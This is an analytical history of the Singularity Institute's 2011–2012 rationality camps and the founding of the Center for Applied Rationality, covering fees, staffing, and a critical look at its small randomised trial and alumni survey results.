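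You start with something you keep doing and regretting, and recall one occasion in as much detail as you can. Then you ask how you would feel about somebody else who did the same. The aim is to feel curious, so if you feel something else, such as annoyance, you ask that feeling to step aside. Next you imagine the part of you that produces the behaviour as a character, with a face and perhaps a name, and ask it when it is active, what it is trying to achieve and what it is afraid of. You assume that it means well and is at least giving you useful information. If you can see a solution, you try to reach an agreement with it. If not, you may still understand the habit better and mind it less.

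Quirk tried the procedure on some friends, who reported some success. It did little for his own procrastination, but he thought it was better suited to emotional problems and anxieties. He also thought it was healthier to treat one's drives as independent characters than to try to suppress them. His friends' reports are weak evidence, but Quirk claimed little more than that the procedure was "pretty cute" and probably did some good.

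None of the classes that Faben and Quirk described, or the later ones that Faben listed, were about AI. The application form did include a question about whether applicants had read *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more and thought better, with a note not to be discouraged if they hadn't. Even the one-week minicamp had spent some time on existential risk, but a course without AI is consistent with Murray's wider case for the boot camp. Participants may have discussed AI over dinner, but there is no account of it.

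### "Less successful than Minicamp"

The institute said little about the boot camp after it ended. In *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*, Yudkowsky called the minicamp "well-received" but mentioned the boot camp without similar praise. wedrifid, whom the institute had accepted for the boot camp that spring, noticed the difference and asked whether anyone had actually claimed that the boot camp was a success. In September 2011 a parent with a full-time job, who had wanted to attend, suggested an evening version in *Rationality Boot [Mini]Camp… night class style?*, not knowing whether the boot camp had taken place, been cancelled or become the minicamp. Muehlhauser, who had taught at the boot camp, replied with plans for a new organisation but did not mention the boot camp. The announcement of the next year's camps, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, quoted the minicamp's survey scores and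 also left out the boot camp.

When somebody asked for evidence in the comments in 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that the boot camp "was less successful than Minicamp". A reader pointed out that this ought to worry the institute, because the boot camp's participants had received more of the rationality teaching. If more teaching gave a worse result, perhaps the teaching was not what had made the minicamp good.

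A former boot camp participant offered two explanations. First, the boot camp required a whole summer free, while the minicamp required only a week, so the boot camp's participants were younger, more often students, and had less going on in their lives. Second, living and eating together in a crowded house was fun for a week, but after a few weeks people missed their privacy.

A reader replied that these were good reasons for the boot camp to be less enjoyable but not for it to teach less, and that younger people with fewer commitments should, if anything, benefit more. The reader concluded that SilasBarta had been right, and that the institute used "success" to mean how awesome everyone thought a camp was, not how much rationality anyone had learned.

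The objection is strong, since the institute had published no measure of learning for either camp, and not even a survey for the boot camp. But it doesn't entirely rule out the explanations. People who are tired of each other probably learn less, and someone with a salary, a marriage and a career has more decisions on which to use a new technique than a student on a summer break, as several of the minicamp's success stories show. The timing of feedback also matters. People surveyed on the last day of a one-week camp are at their most excited, whereas ten weeks is long enough for the excitement to wear off and for people to notice which techniques they have stopped using, so a long camp could teach more than a short one and still leave a worse impression.

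A reply in the same thread, apparently from Yudkowsky, said that the staff had a good model of what had gone wrong, and that it involved "specific managers performing worse than others". It named nobody, because explaining further would have bad social consequences. It added that the institute had tried two experiments and was repeating the one that worked better. That was a sensible practical decision, but if management was the main trouble, the comparison is very weak evidence on whether ten weeks is too long. The camps also differed in size, participants and living conditions, any of which could account for the result.

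The postmortem that Murray had promised might have separated these causes, as might the follow-up that a boot camp participant volunteered to do in 2012. Yudkowsky at first called the volunteering "pretty strong evidence", since people almost never volunteer for things and then do them. A reader answered that it would be strong evidence once the volunteer had done the follow-up. Yudkowsky conceded the point, replying, "One cannot update on evidence one has not yet received." No results from the follow-up have turned up.

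## The 2012 minicamps and the founding of CFAR

On 29 March 2012 Salamon announced three more minicamps in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two would last three days (11–13 May and 22–24 June) and one eight days (21–28 July), with about two dozen people at each. Salamon, Muehlhauser and Critch were to teach again. The list of instructors now also included Yudkowsky, who had only visited the first minicamp, and two newcomers, Julia Galef and Michael Smith.

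The plan in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* was much like the previous year's. It called for five hours of core sessions a day instead of six, mostly exercises, split between morning and evening. It again included Fermi calculations, Bayes' theorem, body language and dress, as well as soccer, poker and karaoke. The staff also hoped to find future teachers among the participants.

The biggest change was that existential risk, which had taken up nine of the 48 planned hours in 2011, no longer had any classes. Anyone interested could raise it in a one-to-one meeting, which could also cover careers or starting a local LessWrong group, or could talk to the institute's staff about where to donate. Salamon described both as entirely optional. The 2011 announcement had put existential risk in its title, so dropping the classes was a shift towards teaching rationality for its own sake.

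### What a weekend cost

The first minicamp had been free. The new ones cost $650 for three days and $1,500 for eight, including meals and a bed in a shared room. A few scholarships were available. One reader calculated that the fee and a flight would come to two months' salary. Another asked to stay in a hostel and buy groceries instead. A third, who had relatives nearby, was told that commuters might pay about half.

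Yudkowsky gave figures to show that the camps were not a fundraiser for the institute. Food and lodging cost around $115 per person per night, and a three-day camp involved four nights, which took $460 of the $650 fee and left $190. If 24 people paid in full, the institute would have $4,560 for everything else. Salamon wrote that each camp took about five people more than a month of full-time work, most of them on $3,000 a month, so wages alone came to roughly $15,000. Some of that work went into lessons the staff could reuse, but a weekend camp clearly lost money.

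Reinhart, the Valve employee who had attended in 2011, compared the minicamp with a seven-day guitar camp he had booked for $2,000. He valued the minicamp a fair amount more, but wouldn't necessarily have paid $3,000 for it.

### "Similar workshop format, different content"

The first person to object to the advertisement liked the minicamp and expected to apply, having seen Matt Elder "level up" after the 2011 camp. But they would have been uncomfortable showing the post to anyone outside LessWrong, because they thought it resembled things people are rightly wary of, such as multilevel marketing and Christian retreats. They asked for a breakdown of costs, a timetable and one specific exercise. Another reader thought the post, with its testimonials, made the camp sound like a run-of-the-mill self-help seminar scam.

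Salamon largely agreed about the form, replying that the minicamp was "kind of" a standard workshop, like one on public speaking or Italian cooking, except that it taught Bayesian mathematics, microeconomics and the science of common human errors. She wondered whether the testimonials and survey scores had been misleading, and said she had meant only that people much like the readers had enjoyed the camp. She advised anyone who wanted proof that it would change their life to wait for a later year, and admitted that the staff might never have such proof. Her claim, made before anyone had paid, was more careful than "wildly successful".

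A reader replied that self-help is hard to judge from outside because good material is mixed in with the scams, and because people are terrible at judging what a course has done for them, especially just after they have spent money and effort on it. Others suggested better feedback forms, and one recommended the Net Promoter Score, which asks how likely people are to recommend something and subtracts the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. This would have measured enthusiasm more precisely, but not learning. A former professional trainer wrote that feedback forms had mainly kept the boss happy, and that testing what people had learned was most useful.

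### A charity founded just in case

By then the institute was preparing to hand the teaching to a separate organisation. Its articles of incorporation, dated 18 July 2011, gave its name as the Feynman Foundation. Salamon later explained that some people had filed for a nonprofit "just in case", before it had any paid staff and before she had met Galef or Smith, because tax-exempt status takes so long to get.

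That explanation casts doubt on one date in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, which lists 26 July 2011 as the day the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) approved the charity. That is only eight days after the date on the articles. The IRS can make an exemption effective from well before its decision. In a letter of 15 June 2010, for example, the IRS (2010) told the Litquake Foundation, an unrelated charity in San Francisco, that its exemption ran from 30 September 2009. The timeline also gives 26 July as the day the articles were approved. Most likely California registered the corporation that day and the IRS later backdated the exemption to match.

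The early paperwork also explains why sources disagree about CFAR's age. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 gives 2011 as the year of formation, while its *Official Records* page gives 2012, when it began to operate under its present name.

Before settling on that name, the staff called the project the Rationality Group or Rationality Org, and in the minicamp announcement it was the Center for Modern Rationality. The institute announced the name Center for Applied Rationality on 8 May 2012, three days before the first camp. The Feynman Foundation legally changed its name to this on 10 July, eleven days before the last camp.

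Karnofsky's long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, is dated 11 May, the day the first camp began, and links to the minicamp announcement. The camps had done little to address his earlier concern about the staff's lack of achievements, since the only figures the institute had published about the camps were scores from the 2011 exit survey.

Salamon, Galef and Smith had started working together at the institute around the end of 2011. Galef had lived in New York, where she presented *Rationally Speaking*, a podcast sponsored by the New York City Skeptics. She moved to Berkeley and became CFAR's president. Smith, who had a doctorate in mathematics education, was the only instructor with academic training in how people learn. Salamon, Amodei, Galef and colleagues recalled in *Why CFAR?* (2013), a fundraising appeal, that in October 2012 they had "no money and little visible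 means of obtaining more".

### What CFAR kept

CFAR kept the short residential course and began to make money from it. By the end of 2013, a workshop lasted about four days and cost $3,900 to attend, and one in the Bay Area brought in about $25,000 more than it cost to run, not counting salaries and office rent. The staff wrote that the early minicamps had not even covered room and board. If that included the 2012 camps, either many participants had scholarships or the venues cost more than Yudkowsky had expected.

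Several exercises survived in new forms. In a talk at the Skepticon conference as president of the new organisation, Galef listed questions that people ought to ask about a claim but usually don't. One was how the world would look if the claim were true and if it were false, which is most of Salamon's litany from 2011. The staff threw away more than a dozen versions of the Bayes class before they found one that worked. It began by helping people notice what they intuitively expected to happen.

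CFAR also asked the public for exercises. On the day Salamon announced the minicamps, Yudkowsky posted the first request, as part of a prize competition. In April, CFAR asked for ways to teach people to be specific, which the boot camp had tried to do by having participants list examples.

Galef argued that people will do the work of becoming more rational only if it helps with things they already care about. She described a student who had been offered a job in Silicon Valley that paid $70,000 a year more than his current one. He was reluctant to leave his friends and family, so he imagined that he already had the job and asked himself whether he would take a $70,000 pay cut to live near them. He decided he would not. Galef concluded that much of his reluctance had been status quo bias, a preference for the way things already are. The exercise shows that his answer depended on his starting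 point, but it doesn't show which answer was right, because imagining himself settled in California may have biased him towards staying there.

Ben Hoffman, who had praised the 2011 minicamp in a testimonial, later attended a CFAR workshop and compared the two in *CFAR – Second Impression and a Bleg*. He found the classes far more specific and practical than in 2011, but was disappointed that much of the material on epistemic rationality seemed to have been neglected, postponed or dropped. Salamon contacted him to ask what CFAR should try again, and Hoffman pledged $23,000 to improve the epistemic rationality part of the curriculum.

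The staff agreed that they had found productivity and planning easier to teach than how to form accurate beliefs. They said that few people feel a need for more accurate beliefs unless they are working on something like existential risk, where there is little data to correct them, and that there was less existing material to borrow. Both reasons are plausible, and both would push a course that depends on fees towards personal effectiveness.

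### The randomised trial

For the summer 2012 camps, the staff admitted some applicants at random, a step they had put off in 2011. They surveyed those who got in and those who didn't, before the camps and again about a year later, and asked them to have friends fill in a survey about them. They also followed two non-randomised groups, one of other camp participants who agreed to take part in the study and one of people recruited through LessWrong for comparison.

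Random admission deals with the main objection to the 2011 comparison, because the people admitted and those not admitted should, on average, be equally talented and ambitious.

The staff also interviewed people about intellectual topics before the camps and scored their answers for epistemic rationality. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so the staff did not repeat the interviews afterwards. This was understandable, but it removed the measure closest to what the camps were supposed to teach.

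*Why CFAR?* reports that the staff randomly admitted 15 applicants and had 17 controls. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved, but participants scored higher on two questions about emotional stability (p = .002) and on a short scale of general self-efficacy, the belief that you can solve the problems you meet (p = .007). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the camp had no effect.

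The trial's disappointing results are evidence against enormous benefits, but they provide very little evidence about modest ones. With groups of 15 and 17, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. A difference that large would put the average participant ahead of 84% of the controls, and hardly any course raises people's income that much in a year.

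The encouraging results have a different problem, which is that the staff asked many questions. A standard but rather strict correction multiplies each p-value by the number of outcomes tested. The emotional stability result would stay within the usual limit of .05 if the staff had tested up to 25 outcomes, and the self-efficacy result if they had tested up to seven. They did not say how many they had tested, only that there was a "much larger number of negative results". Participants were also rating themselves, after a course that encouraged them to see problems as solvable.

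One reader was delighted that CFAR had run a trial but felt that the staff had reported the negative evidence and then ignored it, and asked whether any result would ever persuade them to close. Vaniver, who had criticised the plan for the boot camp, had never expected a minicamp to raise income, happiness or exercise within a year. Another reader found it strange to test for changes nobody expected. Salamon answered that they had launched the trial knowing it was unlikely to tell them much, and that any result around p = .05 would probably be a fluke. The purpose was to find out which hypotheses deserved a more careful test. That is a reasonable use for a small trial if the careful test follows.

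### The alumni study

The next large study, *2015 Longitudinal Study*, had no control group. It compared people's answers shortly before a CFAR workshop with their answers about a year later. Dan Keys, CFAR's research associate, explained that a randomised trial would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping them away for a year. Doing without a control group let him study many more people, but he could not tell directly how much they would have changed without the workshop.

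| | 2012 trial | Alumni study |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | Summer 2012 | February 2014 to April 2015 |
| People | 15 admitted at random, 17 controls | 135 who answered both surveys, out of 196 |
| Compared with | Applicants not admitted | Their own earlier answers |
| Emotional stability | Higher (p = .002) | Up 0.13 standard deviations |
| General self-efficacy | Higher (p = .007) | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
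| Happiness | No visible rise | Up 0.19 standard deviations |
| Income | No visible rise | No significant change |

Keys treated the rises in emotional stability and self-efficacy as replications of the trial, but they match its results in direction but not in size. A p-value of .002 in groups as small as the trial's requires a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, while the difference in the alumni study was 0.13. The way the staff made the comparison could explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Keys warned that studies measuring many outcomes in small samples produce false positives and exaggerate effects.

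The largest improvement, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how people said they approached projects, for example by thinking about obstacles in advance. Keys advised putting less weight on this result, because CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and they may have learned which answer sounds best. People also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They did not work longer hours.

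He considered other explanations. People who had gained nothing might not have bothered with the second survey, and the first tenth to reply reported much bigger improvements than everyone else. But the later replies showed only a slight downward trend, and when he extended it to the people who never answered, the average effect barely fell. People might also have signed up at a low point and recovered naturally. He asked the CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high point or a low one, and the five who replied were split. I find this check much less convincing than the first because it rests on five colleagues' guesses.

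The study did not focus on accurate belief, but it did test four reasoning errors. On three of them, participants showed no measurable bias before the workshop, so there was nothing to improve. The fourth test described Jack, who is married, looking at Anne, and Anne looking at George, who is unmarried, and asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Anne is married. The answer is yes either way, because if she is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% of participants got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

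### Late results

In December 2013 CFAR's staff promised to post the details of the 2012 trial on their blog "soon". A reader later advised people not to donate until CFAR published its trials. A staff member conceded that a claim on CFAR's website was out of date and reflected badly on them, and said they would probably randomise admissions again in 2015.

When Keys posted the alumni study on LessWrong in December 2015, CFAR had still not published the full results of the trial. A reader who had been in the control group said this was disappointing and made them trust the new data less. CFAR replied that the reader was right, and that its staff had thought the trial too small to be informative and had not taken the time to write it up, which "in retrospect" was a mistake. A list of all CFAR's before-and-after workshop surveys, posted in the same discussion, included no second randomised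 trial.

The reader's reaction was fair, because an organisation that publishes its encouraging studies promptly and its discouraging ones late gives a flattering picture even if every number is correct. However, the staff had reported the main disappointments in a 2013 fundraising appeal, where they could easily have left them out.

The same appeal contains a good reason not to rely on satisfaction scores. When CFAR asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 whether they were glad they came, the mean was 9.3, the same as at the first minicamp in 2011. Yet the staff were sure that the workshops had become much better, and Hoffman, who had seen both, agreed. If they were right, the scores did not reflect the improvement.

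### Back to AI

The work had always kept some connection to AI. In August 2012, just after the last minicamp, the first Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) brought mathematically gifted high-school students to Berkeley. The staff later gave AI as one reason for the programme. They wrote that if AI did turn out to be dangerous, there was a significant chance that at least one key figure in its development would have had outstanding maths results at school, and that a larger SPARC might be able to help that person prepare. In 2015 CFAR ran a summer fellowship for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

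In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety, a subject she had made optional in 2012. Galef stepped down as president at about the same time, and Salamon replaced her. From 2018 the two organisations ran joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. That year CFAR took in about $2.2 million, half of it from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to CFAR's *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future*.

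CFAR stopped its normal workshops in 2020, during the pandemic, and called the break a sabbatical. Its *Official Records* page, which has tax filings up to 2022, lists a recent grant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for programmes aimed at AI safety researchers. A June 2025 LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, links to the 2012 minicamp announcement.

Salamon later wrote about why CFAR had not got further with a real art of rationality. She looked for conditions that would make the job hard for anyone and that had gradually drawn CFAR towards work less likely to succeed. One was the difficulty of telling which techniques work. Another was that most fields reward manipulating people more than thinking clearly. A former employee replied that the task had been extremely ambitious from the start, that there may have been few people with the right qualities to train,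 and that the benefits might take ten years to show, which would leave the teachers almost no way to learn from their mistakes.
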